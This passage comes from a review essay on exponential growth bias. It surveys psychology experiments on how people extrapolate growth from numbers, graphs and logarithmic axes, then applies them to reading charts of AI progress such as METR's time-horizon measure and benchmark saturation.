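| Levy–Tasoff, λ = 0 | 1 + 20 | 21 |
| Stango–Zinman, θ = 0.8 | 2^4 | 16 |

A person who treats the growth as simple addition underestimates the result by a factor of about 50,000. Even the "half-biased" people in the table underestimate it by factors of about 300 and 1,000, so a modest improvement in intuition would not help much with growth this fast.

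Stango and Zinman define the bias as a tendency to "linearize" exponential functions, but for any θ between 0 and 1, their formula produces a slower exponential, not a straight line. Distinguishing people who extrapolate in a straight line from those who follow a slower exponential requires asking about more than one date. With a θ of 0.78, the slower exponential reaches 21 after 20 periods, the same as simple addition. But it is at 4.6 after 10 periods and 441 after 40, while the straight line is at 11 and 41.

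In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) classify formulas of this kind as "as-if" models, which predict what people will believe about a growing quantity but don't describe how they arrive at the belief. Such predictions are enough for many purposes. Levy and Tasoff, for instance, show that a person with the bias will keep revising her plans. If she has savings, she underestimates how fast they grow, later finds more money than she expected and decides to spend more. If she is in debt, she later finds that she owes more than she expected.

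### Faster growth and longer periods

Both formulas imply that the bias causes small errors when growth is slow and large ones when it is fast. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a dissertation mainly about beliefs on AI, tested this with 455 participants and annual growth rates from 10% to 500%. At 10% growth, 61% of participants underestimated the value after 20 years, and at 50% growth, 97.6% did.

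The result at 10% is weaker than it may look, because half of people would be too low if they guessed at random around the correct answer, and 61% is not far above half. A quantity that grows by 10% a year for 20 years reaches 6.7 times its starting value, while adding 10% of the starting value each year gives 3 times. Anyone who added this way would have been too low, so the 39% who were not too low must have done something else.

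At 50% growth, the true multiple is 3,325 and simple addition gives 11. Almost nobody guesses above 3,325 by accident, so the percentage of people who guess too low is a poor measure of accuracy. It counts an answer of 3,000 the same as an answer of 11. At 500% growth, the true multiple is about 3.7 quadrillion, a number most people have no intuition for.

People also underestimate growth when it continues for a long time at an ordinary rate. In the first experiment of *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (McKenzie and Liersch, 2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years, so they grossly underestimated the balance at retirement. At 5% a year, 1,000 dollars would become 7,040 in 40 years, but a person who adds 50 dollars for each year would expect 3,000. Most of the participants were undergraduates, who have had little experience of saving over decades. The result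 still matters because the question was familiar and practical, unlike one about a pollution index that multiplies by 2.7 every year.

### Extrapolating from graphs

The 1975 results suggested that graphs make people's predictions worse, even though a graph lets them continue a curve by eye instead of doing arithmetic. With a β of 0.04 and an α of 1, a person who sees the pollution index as a curve would predict 181 five years later, only 33 above the last value of 148.

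Timmers and Wagenaar looked at graphs again in 1977 with a task that required no numbers. Each of 72 pictures showed the beginnings of two curves, one heading for the top edge and one for the bottom, and 27 students said which would reach its edge sooner. The correct answer was always that they would arrive together. One curve in each picture started steep and then flattened, while the other started flat and then steepened. The students chose the flattening curve 67% of the time. That curve fell in half the pictures and rose in the other half, so a preference for one direction can't explain the result.

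The error was large for the most strongly bent curves and absent for the nearly straight ones. One would expect this if people judge a curve by the part they can see, because a flattening curve has already covered most of the distance, while a steepening one still has its fastest stretch ahead.

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, showed a larger sample of 521 people scatterplots with a linear or exponential trend and varying amounts of noise. Participants answered by pointing to a position or giving a number, and the vertical axis was either ordinary or logarithmic. They continued the linear trends precisely and with almost no bias, but not the exponential ones, so the trouble with exponential curves doesn't come from carelessness or a general inability to read scatterplots.

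Mathematical training seems to protect people less than one might hope from exponential growth bias. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* compared humanities students with formal science students before and after a short lesson. The two groups did equally well before the lesson, but the formal science students improved more after it. They apparently had knowledge that they didn't use until they were reminded of it.

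### Overconfidence

People who underestimate exponential growth usually don't realize it. Hutzler and colleagues (2021) studied this bias in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that people grossly underestimated the growth and were too confident in their estimates.

Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked whether people know what kind of help they need. They separated arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual errors, such as not understanding that growth compounds. Participants strongly overestimated their accuracy, even though they earned money for good answers. The amount they would pay for help with the arithmetic was almost unrelated to how much that help would have improved their answers.

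This makes the bias harder to correct than ordinary ignorance. People who know they can't work out compound interest in their heads will look for a calculator. But a calculator won't help someone who thinks of the growth as addition, because they will use it to add when they should multiply, and the exact answer may make them more confident.

### Why people guess too low

The simplest explanation is that people add when they should multiply. McKenzie and Liersch's savers fit it well. The falling series do not. A straight line through 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403 drops below zero in the next year, so people who extended the last step would predict far too steep a fall. Timmers and Wagenaar's students made the opposite mistake and predicted values that were too high. (This is not quite conclusive, since the students may have started with a straight line and dropped it when they saw that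 it led to a negative index.)

Jones (1977) suggested a more flexible version of the idea, in which people might fit the simplest polynomial that passes through the numbers they see. This curve bends upwards, but less strongly than an exponential. If people do this, those who see more numbers should give higher and more accurate answers, because a polynomial through more points bends more.

Wagenaar and Timmers tested this prediction in 1978 in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. They gave 128 psychology students at Leiden three, five or seven numbers from the same stretch of an exponential series, with 20 seconds per problem. The results for the slowest series, which ran from 3 to 148, are below. The typical answers come from the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the data.

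| Numbers shown | Answer predicted by Jones's theory | Typical answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 737 | 780 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 2,625 | 440 | 8,100 |
| 7 | 4,035 | 320 | 8,100 |

Jones's theory is nearly right when students were given three numbers, but badly wrong when they were given five or seven. More data made the students' answers worse. Wagenaar and Timmers had found the same effect in experiments that didn't use numbers.

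Their explanation was that people know the series is multiplying but use too small a multiplier. The best evidence for this comes from the 1975 study, in which people who predicted one year at a time applied the same multiplier at every step. If they had been adding, the multiplier would have shrunk with each step. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, took Wagenaar's side in a later exchange with Jones. By then nobody in the dispute doubted that people underestimate exponential growth, but Keren conceded that the mental calculation behind the underestimates was less clear.

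The 1978 data don't support the multiplier explanation very well, because β was close to zero in every condition. When students saw five numbers, their typical answer was about 3 times the last number for the slowest series and 3.5 times for the fastest, while the correct multiples were 55 and about 600. The students seem to have taken the last number, raised it by a modest factor and paid almost no attention to how fast the series was growing. Psychologists use the term anchoring for this tendency to start from a given number and not move far enough away from it.

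Wagenaar and Timmers proposed that people judge growth by the first few differences between neighbouring numbers. This would explain why people gave higher answers after seeing three numbers than after seeing seven. The first difference is 17 in the series 3, 20, 148, but only 2 in 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. Anchoring alone can't explain the higher answers, since both series end on the same number. The proposal would also explain why people did well with falling series, where the biggest differences come first, and why they preferred flattening curves.

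The most likely explanation seems to be a combination of the two, in which people start from the last value and adjust it using differences instead of ratios. But the design of the 1978 experiment may have encouraged them to use differences. Only 4 of the 16 problems each student saw were truly exponential. In the other 12, Wagenaar and Timmers had added a constant of about 100, 200 or 300 to every number, which leaves the differences unchanged but hides the constant ratio. A student who looked for a constant ratio would have found none in most of the problems and might reasonably have stopped looking.

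### What the tasks leave out

Participants in these experiments didn't have to decide whether the growth would continue. Wagenaar and Timmers asked what value a series would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited", and the 1977 instructions contained a similar condition. Nobody can guarantee this for a real trend, and Schonger and Sele note that most or all exponential growth has some limit. A low forecast for a real technology therefore doesn't by itself show whether the forecaster underestimated the growth or judged it correctly but expected it to slow down.

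Some participants may have been similarly cautious in the laboratory. A pollution index that goes from 3 to 22,026 in nine years is hard to believe, and Timmers and Wagenaar expected many readers to find it so. A student who answered 2,000 might have misjudged the growth or ignored an unrealistic instruction. Asking each participant what rule they think the series follows before asking for a prediction would help to separate these two explanations.

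The bans on calculation also limit the results. The students in 1977 and 1978 had 20 or 30 seconds and no tools, so the experiments measured first impressions. The results apply much more directly to someone who glances at a chart in a newspaper than to a professional forecaster, who can get the arithmetic right with a spreadsheet. But the work by Cordes and colleagues suggests that tools remove only part of the problem.

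The growth rates are less of a concern. An index that grows 2.7-fold every year doubles about every eight months, which is not extreme for an AI trend.

The experiments also don't give a single figure for the size of the bias. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, planned a systematic review of studies about epidemics. Out of 365 papers, they read 50 in full and kept 11 or 12 (their protocol gives both numbers). They decided against calculating an average effect because the studies' methods and outcomes differed too much. An average across the wider literature would also be a poor guide to the error for any particular trend, because the error depends heavily on the growth rate, the length of the period and the form of the question.

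## Experiments on ways of presenting growth

A writer can report the same growth as a percentage or a doubling time, list the past values or plot them, and draw the plot on an ordinary or a logarithmic axis. Psychologists call equivalent versions like these frames. Most experiments comparing frames for exponential growth date from the spring of 2020, when newspapers published COVID-19 charts every day and researchers wanted to know which ones people understood. Some frames greatly reduce people's underestimation of growth, but a frame that makes one question easier can make another harder.

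### Growth rates and doubling times

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave an online questionnaire to 459 students at Swiss universities, none of whom were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The questionnaire was about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Schonger and Sele asked the students not to use calculators and paid them all the same fee, so nobody could earn more by looking up the answer.

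About half the students, chosen at random, learned that cases were growing by 26% a day and that measures such as hand-washing and distancing would reduce this to 9%. The rest learned that cases were doubling every three days and that the measures would lengthen this to eight days. Apart from small rounding differences, the growth is the same. In each half, some students estimated numbers of cases and others estimated lengths of time. These are the results for the 227 students who estimated cases:

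| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, growth rate | Median answer, doubling time | Too low, growth rate | Too low, doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% | 41% |
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% | 67% |
| Cases avoided by the measures | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94% | 87% |

Schonger and Sele analysed the same 227 students again in their 2021 paper, so the two papers amount to one experiment.

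With fast growth, the number of cases doubles ten times in 30 days. The median answer corresponds to about four doublings in the growth-rate group and eight in the doubling-time group. Rounding 974 to 1,000 and doubling it eight times gives exactly 256,000, so some students in the second group may have used the right method but stopped too early. People given a doubling time can fairly easily see that they should divide 30 by 3 and double that many times. People given a growth rate would have to multiply by 1.26 thirty times, which hardly anyone can do in their head.

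With slow growth, the median answer was 61% too low in the growth-rate group and 14% too high in the doubling-time group. Thirty days is 3.75 doubling times of eight days each, and a student who rounded this up to four would have got about 15,600. Doubling times can therefore lead to mild overestimates, but these are much smaller than the underestimates from growth rates.

Doubling times helped much less when students had to compare two rates of growth. The number of cases avoided is the difference between the two forecasts, but many students' answers didn't match their own forecasts. Schonger and Sele used a regression to compare the two. Among students who answered the comparison question first, an extra 100 cases in the difference between their forecasts went with only 37 more in their estimate of cases avoided if they were given growth rates, and 14 more if they were given doubling times.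 Among students who made the forecasts first, the figures were 69 and 81.

The order of the questions was random, so making the forecasts first probably caused the improvement, though each of these groups had only 35 to 50 students. Writers explaining the effect of a change in growth rate should therefore probably give both end values rather than leave readers to compare the rates.

### Amounts and times

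The other 232 students said how long it would take to reach a million cases and how much time the measures would gain.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, growth rate | Median answer, doubling time | Biased, growth rate | Biased, doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a million cases, fast growth | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 42% | 21% |
| Time to a million cases, slow growth | 80 days | 90 days | 80 days | 54% | 28% |
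| Time gained by the measures | 50 days | 60 days | 50 days | 44% | 36% |

(An answer counts as biased if it makes the growth too slow or the time gained too short.)

Asking for a time makes the problem almost linear. If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T days, its value after t days is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

and the time it takes to reach N is

t = T × log₂(N/N₀)

Going from 974 cases to a million takes about ten doublings, or 10T days if cases double every T days. That is 30 days if T is 3 and 80 days if T is 8, so the measures delay the millionth case by 50 days. When students have to find the number of cases after 30 days instead, T is in the exponent, and they have to compare 2^10 with 2^3.75.

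The same misjudgement also causes a smaller error when people estimate a time than when they estimate an amount. Suppose cases double ten times in 30 days to reach one million, and a person perceives only 80% of the doublings. She would expect about 250,000 cases after 30 days, which is 75% too low, but she would expect the millionth case after 37.5 days, which is only 25% too late.

Timmers and Wagenaar's students also estimated dates well in 1977, but the correct date was the same in every problem. In the Swiss experiment the correct times differed, and the doubling-time group's median answers were right for all three. The growth-rate group's results are less convincing because its median answers of 30, 90 and 60 days (one, three and two months) look like rough guesses that happened to be close to the correct times. Between 42% and 54% of this group were biased, about the share one would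 expect from guesses scattered evenly around the correct answer.

Schonger and Sele conclude that giving people doubling times and asking them for a time eliminates the bias in judging the measures. The median student in that group showed no bias, but 36% still gave too few days. Asking for times reduced the share of biased answers by 46 to 48 percentage points when growth was fast, but by only 11 to 13 when it was slow. Some decisions also require an amount. A hospital ordering beds for next month needs to know how many patients to expect, and a student who correctly said "80 days" might not have been able to work that out.

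### Knowing about the bias

At the end of the experiment, Schonger and Sele showed each student the fast-growth question again and asked how most other participants had answered it. Among students who had estimated cases, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought the others' answers were too low. Most of these students had guessed too low themselves. Schonger and Sele conclude that being aware of the bias does not prevent it.

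They are probably right, but the students were asked about other people, and only after giving their own answers. A student could believe that most people underestimate epidemics and consider herself an exception. Among the students who had estimated times, 66% thought the others' answers were too long, although the median answer was exactly right. Many students therefore seem to have been repeating a general belief, common in the news at the time, without knowing which questions people get wrong. Schonger and Sele also didn't warn a randomly chosen group beforehand, so their results can't show whether a warning at the right moment would help.

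### Numbers, tables and graphs

*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) tested whether people forecast better from numbers or from a graph. The participants were 334 workers from 43 countries on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each saw three weekly COVID-19 case counts from an unnamed country and predicted the next two, with a bonus for predictions within 5% of the actual count. A random half saw the counts as numbers, and the others saw them on a graph.

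Banerjee and colleagues scored each forecast on a logarithmic scale, where 0 meant a correct forecast and 1 meant a forecast of no growth. The score is roughly the share of the real doublings that a person missed. It averaged 0.48 with graphs and 0.37 with numbers. If cases grew eightfold, the typical person with a graph would have predicted about threefold growth, and the typical person with numbers about 3.7-fold. Showing numbers instead of graphs reduced the error, but most of it remained. Part of the difference may come from errors in reading the graph, because people who misread three points will make a bad forecast even if they understand the growth.

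Participants from countries with over 1,000 cases did worse than those from countries with fewer than 100, so having watched an epidemic grow didn't seem to help. Banerjee and colleagues found this puzzling and suggested that hope might be the reason.

*How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID‑19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) reports three larger experiments, also on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw five weekly totals of American cases in a line graph or a table, and forecast the totals three, six and nine days ahead. In the first two experiments, a further group read the numbers in the text of a news article. The third experiment reused the data from the first two but attributed them to a "hypothetical country". Table viewers were more accurate than graph viewers in all four comparisons, but graph viewers were more confident in three of the four, by about 3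 or 4 points on a 100-point scale.

These are the average nine-day forecasts from the first two experiments. The last row extends the growth rate between the final two data points for another nine days.

| | Forecast from late March | Forecast from early April |
|---|---|---|
| Graph viewers | 263,000 | 807,000 |
| Text readers | 278,000 | 796,000 |
| Table viewers | 281,000 | 718,000 |
| Actual cases | 341,000 | 678,000 |
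| Same growth rate continued | 770,000 | 980,000 |

The epidemic slowed in both periods, so the actual numbers were far below what steady exponential growth would have produced. In March, table viewers expected faster growth than graph viewers did, which brought them closer to both the real number and the exponential trend. In April, they expected slower growth than graph viewers did, which brought them closer to the real number but further from the trend. The April result therefore isn't evidence that tables help people continue an exponential series. Table viewers may have noticed sooner that growth was slowing, which is a different but equally useful skill.

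Fansher and colleagues suggest that table viewers may have noticed the totals gaining about one digit a week and added another digit for each forecast. This fits the March data fairly well, since the five totals had two, three, four, five and five digits. It fits the April data badly, because anyone who added a digit to 393,782 would have forecast millions. It is also hard to explain why text readers, who saw the same numbers as the table viewers, did no better in April than people with a graph.

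The experiments have other weaknesses. Fansher and colleagues excluded 400 of the 1,198 participants in the first experiment because they forecast that a running total would fall, which is impossible. The researchers also changed their planned analysis so much that they call the results of the first two experiments exploratory. Earlier research on other kinds of data doesn't show whether tables or graphs work better either. Fansher and colleagues cite a 1984 review by DeSanctis in which 12 studies favoured tables, seven favoured graphs and ten found no difference. A writer can avoid the choice by printing the numbers next to the graph, as Banerjee and colleagues recommend.

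### Reading a logarithmic axis

Many newspapers plotted the COVID-19 epidemic on logarithmic axes, which turn exponential growth into a straight line. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 Americans a graph of total US COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. They asked which of two successive six-day periods had added more deaths, and then asked a similar question about an invented infection. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) asked 95 students in Vilnius a more varied set of questions about a graph of invented daily cases in three countries.

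| Question | Correct, ordinary axis | Correct, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Which period added more deaths? (Romano and colleagues) | 84% | 41% |
| Same question, invented infection (Romano and colleagues) | 92% | 10% |
| What is the value halfway between two labels? (Melnik-Leroy and colleagues) | 86% | 42% |
| Which one-day step added more cases? (Melnik-Leroy and colleagues) | 95% | 42% |
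| Did the gap between two countries widen? (Melnik-Leroy and colleagues) | 93% | 54% |
| Which country's path will a third country follow? (Melnik-Leroy and colleagues) | 60% | 96% |

The 10% in the second row is far below what guessing would have scored, so the logarithmic axis must have led people to the wrong answer. Suppose a total goes from 100 to 200 and then to 350. The second step adds more (150 against 100) but is a smaller multiple, so the line rises less on a logarithmic axis. Someone who reads height as amount will choose the first step. A similar mistake explains the third row, where many students read the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500, although it is about 300.

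The first five questions are about amounts, which an ordinary axis shows directly and a logarithmic axis doesn't. Only the last depends on the pattern of growth. One country's outbreak had started later than another's but was growing in a similar way, and this was much easier to see on the logarithmic axis. So the table shows that people read logarithmic axes as ordinary ones, not that they can't use them at all.

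### Predicting from a logarithmic axis

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues conclude that ordinary axes are better for describing data and logarithmic axes for predicting it. This distinction explains much of the conflict between earlier studies, but the evidence about prediction is limited, coming mainly from the one question about which path a country would follow. When the students predicted a number, those with an ordinary axis guessed too low and those with a logarithmic axis guessed too high.

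Romano and colleagues also asked for a prediction, but their result was in the opposite direction. Deaths stood at 39,014, and participants had to forecast the total a week later, which was 54,256. The researchers used a statistical model to define a range of accurate forecasts, from about 49,000 to 63,000. Of the people who saw the ordinary axis, 41% gave a forecast in this range, compared with 30% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also gave higher forecasts. More than half of each group gave forecasts that were unreasonable according to the model.

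By contrast, *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that a logarithmic axis made it easier to anticipate growth of about 31% and made predictions independent of the vertical axis's range. That independence is an advantage because the apparent "knee" of a curve on a linear axis moves with the range.

The shape of the data may explain the disagreement better than the type of question. Ciccione and colleagues showed that people are good at extending straight lines, and growth at a steady rate appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. By mid-April 2020, however, growth in American deaths was slowing, and the logarithmic line in Romano and colleagues' graph had begun to flatten. Their participants had to extend a curve near the top of the scale, where a small error in height means thousands of deaths. None of these experiments varied both the axis and the shape of the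 data enough to confirm this explanation.

### Attitudes

According to the 2020 preprint *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, people who saw a logarithmic axis considered COVID-19 less dangerous, supported policies against it less and were less willing to act themselves. They also predicted its growth less accurately. Education reduced these effects but did not remove them. Ryan and Evers (2021) published the work as *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*.

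Romano and colleagues also claim that the axis changes policy preferences, but their data hardly support this. In a simple comparison of the two groups, no difference in attitudes was statistically significant at the 5% level. Worry about the health crisis came closest (p = 0.08). The groups' attitudes to wearing masks were almost identical.

The significant effects appeared only when Romano and colleagues adjusted for other variables, including whether each person had understood the graph. Far fewer people understood the logarithmic graph than the ordinary one, and those who did were probably better than average with numbers. Comparing people who understood each graph therefore means comparing different kinds of people, which defeats the purpose of random assignment. The adjusted effects are also hard to interpret, because people shown the ordinary graph were more worried and wanted businesses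 closed for longer, but were less in favour of closing them at all.

*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. One group saw a graph of the country's cases on a linear axis, another saw them on a logarithmic axis, and a third saw no graph. The groups didn't differ in their support for staying at home or in when they expected to return to work.

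Fifty-four percent of the participants gave staying at home the highest possible support, so a graph had little room to raise it. Sevi and colleagues point out that Canadians had also been seeing such graphs for weeks and may already have made up their minds. The effect of the axis on attitudes is doubtful. But the survey didn't test whether people understood the graphs, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that they misread logarithmic axes, an effect that is large and consistent.

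### Instruction and forecasting in steps

After the first round of questions, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave their students a two-slide lesson. The students with a logarithmic axis learned that each main label was ten times the one before, and saw extra labels and gridlines in between. Then they answered the same questions again. The share who could tell which step added more cases rose from 42% to 73% among humanities students and to 96% among computer science students. On the ordinary axis, forecasts of a value that should have been 640 rose from an average of 414 to 615 among computer science students, but only from 282 to 406 among humanities students. (The design matches the experiment in *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, so these are probably the same students.)

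Every student received a lesson, so there was no control group. The students had also seen the questions before, and the second graph had better labels. Either could have caused part of the improvement, and Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suggest that the slides may just have made people look more carefully. But extra labels are easy to add, so there is little reason to publish a logarithmic chart that marks only 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

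Another method is to ask for intermediate values before the final one. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite evidence that this significantly reduces the bias. Forecasters who work in steps repeat a small multiplication instead of guessing one enormous number. Their errors still accumulate. Someone who multiplies by 1.8 at each step instead of 2 will reach 357 times the starting value after ten steps, about a third of the correct 1,024. That is still far closer than the median answer in the Swiss growth-rate group, which was about 15 times the starting value.

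According to Fansher and colleagues, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that a short intervention to correct people's view of the epidemic's growth improved their understanding of exponential growth and made them more supportive of social distancing. Changing the axis of a graph had no such clear effect in the experiments by Romano and Sevi. An explanation may have more effect than a graph that people only glance at. It may also persuade in a different way, since telling people that they underestimate an epidemic suggests they should take it more seriously.

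The evidence on teaching is mixed. According to Schonger and Sele, teaching partly reduced the bias in some studies, including the work by Lammers and a field experiment by Song on compound interest in China, but had almost no effect in two others, by Levy and Tasoff and by Foltice and Langer. People who expect savings to grow linearly, as most of McKenzie and Liersch's participants did, will undervalue money they put aside early. An alternative to teaching is to do the calculation for people. In their 2021 paper, Schonger and Sele suggest that lenders might have to disclose doubling times, and even the final sum due, alongside the interest rate.

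### From epidemics to AI

These experiments used epidemics, savings and invented data, and none showed people an AI trend. Fansher and colleagues note that people reason differently about health and money. The researchers are optimistic that the advantage of tables applies elsewhere, because Wagenaar and Sagaria found something similar with a pollution index. But Hamann found errors in that 1975 study, and the difference between tables and graphs was modest to begin with.

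The frames that simplify the arithmetic are more likely to carry over, because the arithmetic is the same for any quantity. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and this time horizon doubles every four months. The horizon would reach a working month of 160 hours after 7.3 doublings, or about 29 months. With a doubling time of seven months, it would take about 51 months. These dates are easy to calculate and compare. After two years, the same two trends give horizons of 64 hours and 11 hours, which most people would find much harder to guess from a monthly growth rate.

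However, the Swiss experiment, like the earlier laboratory tasks, assumed that growth would continue, which is not guaranteed for AI. A doubling time makes it easy to extend a trend, but if the trend slows, readers who extended it correctly will overestimate later values. Fansher and colleagues' participants overestimated the number of cases in April 2020 for much the same reason, even without doubling times. A frame that reduces underestimation might therefore encourage overestimation, particularly if readers aren't told how uncertain the trend is.

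The units used to measure AI progress are also less familiar. People know what a case of COVID-19 or a dollar is, but someone who correctly predicts a time horizon may still not know what a system with that horizon could do. The results on attitudes are the least likely to carry over to AI. They conflict even for COVID-19, and they come from a few weeks when people were frightened, governments were closing businesses and almost everyone had seen the charts.

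A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the same AI trend as a growth rate, a doubling time, a table, or a graph with a linear or logarithmic axis. To distinguish people who misjudge the growth from people who doubt it will last, they would need to ask both what value the trend would reach if it continued and whether people expected it to continue.

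## What charts of AI progress measure

Someone who extends a chart of AI progress correctly still has to know what its vertical axis measures. A chart can show the same test results as the percentage of tasks a system solves, the length of task it can handle, or points on an index. Depending on that choice, the same progress can appear to be levelling off, accelerating sharply or continuing at a steady pace.

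### Percentage scores

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that an AI system solves. A share can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off even if the system's skill keeps rising at the same pace.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, work this out from a common statistical assumption, that newer systems gain the same amount of log-odds every year. (The odds are the number of successes per failure, and log-odds are their logarithm.) If p is the success rate and δ the yearly gain, p rises each year by roughly

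δ × p × (1 − p)

Mertens and colleagues estimate a δ of 0.41 for a large set of text-based work tasks. At that pace, the success rate rises by about 10 percentage points a year when it is near 50%, by less than 4 points at 10% or 90%, and by 0.4 points at 99%. A chess player's results against a steadily improving program follow the same S-curve.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmark designers tend to select tasks that current systems find hard. Designers filtered the questions in HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, for example, against the best language models of the time. The first scores on such a test are therefore low by design, at the bottom of this curve, and the steep part comes later, when it can easily look like a breakthrough.

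Kwa and colleagues work mainly at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's software tasks show how quickly scores on a benchmark can approach the maximum. In the 2025 paper, the set had 170 tasks, and the newest systems solved about half of them. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its progress report for February 2026 described the enlarged set as "now nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). A score of 50% can double only once, so a chart of these percentages would have flattened within about a year even if the systems kept improving.

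### How METR builds a time horizon

METR uses the results to calculate a time horizon, which has no ceiling at 100%. The calculation starts with how long people take. These are five of the tasks:

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
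| Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Speed up a program for testing trades, aiming for 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR hired professionals with about five years of experience to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one attempt takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours. Researchers themselves estimated the lengths of 21 tasks.

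Each AI system then attempts every task about eight times, and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. Longer tasks generally have lower success rates, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results for each system. With t for the human time of a task, the curve can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

h and β are the values that best fit the results. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one for expected scores in chess, with the task in place of the opponent.

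The table below shows the curve for two imaginary systems, with horizons of one hour and two hours. Both curves have a steepness, β, of 0.86, which is typical of METR's early results.

| Human time for the task | Success with a one-hour horizon | Success with a two-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 98% |
| 12 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 64% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 36% | 50% |
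| 5 hours | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 23% |

Doubling the horizon adds less than 15 percentage points to the success rate on tasks of any length. If the horizon doubles from one hour to two, someone who gives the system one-hour tasks would see it succeed 64% of the time instead of 50%, which is useful but hardly feels like a doubling.

Finally, METR plots each system's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic axis. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. The points lie close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR calculates the horizons without using the release dates. The exponential growth is therefore a finding from the data rather than a consequence of the formula.

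### What a time horizon does not mean

In January 2026, METR published a list of the measure's limits, which one of the 2025 paper's main authors wrote because people kept misreading the measure. The two hours in a "two-hour horizon" are a person's working time, but the most common mistake is to think they are how long the AI system works. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for new measurements, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

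The person in question is also new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular maintainers of METR's code to fix the same problems. Two hours of a contractor's work would then correspond to between 7 and 24 minutes of a maintainer's. An employer who compares a system's horizon with the working day of experienced staff will considerably overestimate what the system can do.

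A time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a system operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

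The horizon can't be converted into a share of jobs either. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over. METR explains in its list that a system which needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

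METR has since tried to include less tidy work. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers longer and more open-ended tasks. Two of the results were that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review).

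The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He argues that systems complete much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark suggests. By his account, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. This seriously challenges the practical meaning of the horizon, but data on use have their own bias, because employees choose which tasks to hand over and may try harder ones as the systems improve.

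### Success rates of 50%, 80% and 99%

Many people would not delegate work to a system that fails half the time, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. In the 2025 paper, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so requiring more reliability lowered the trend line but barely changed its slope.

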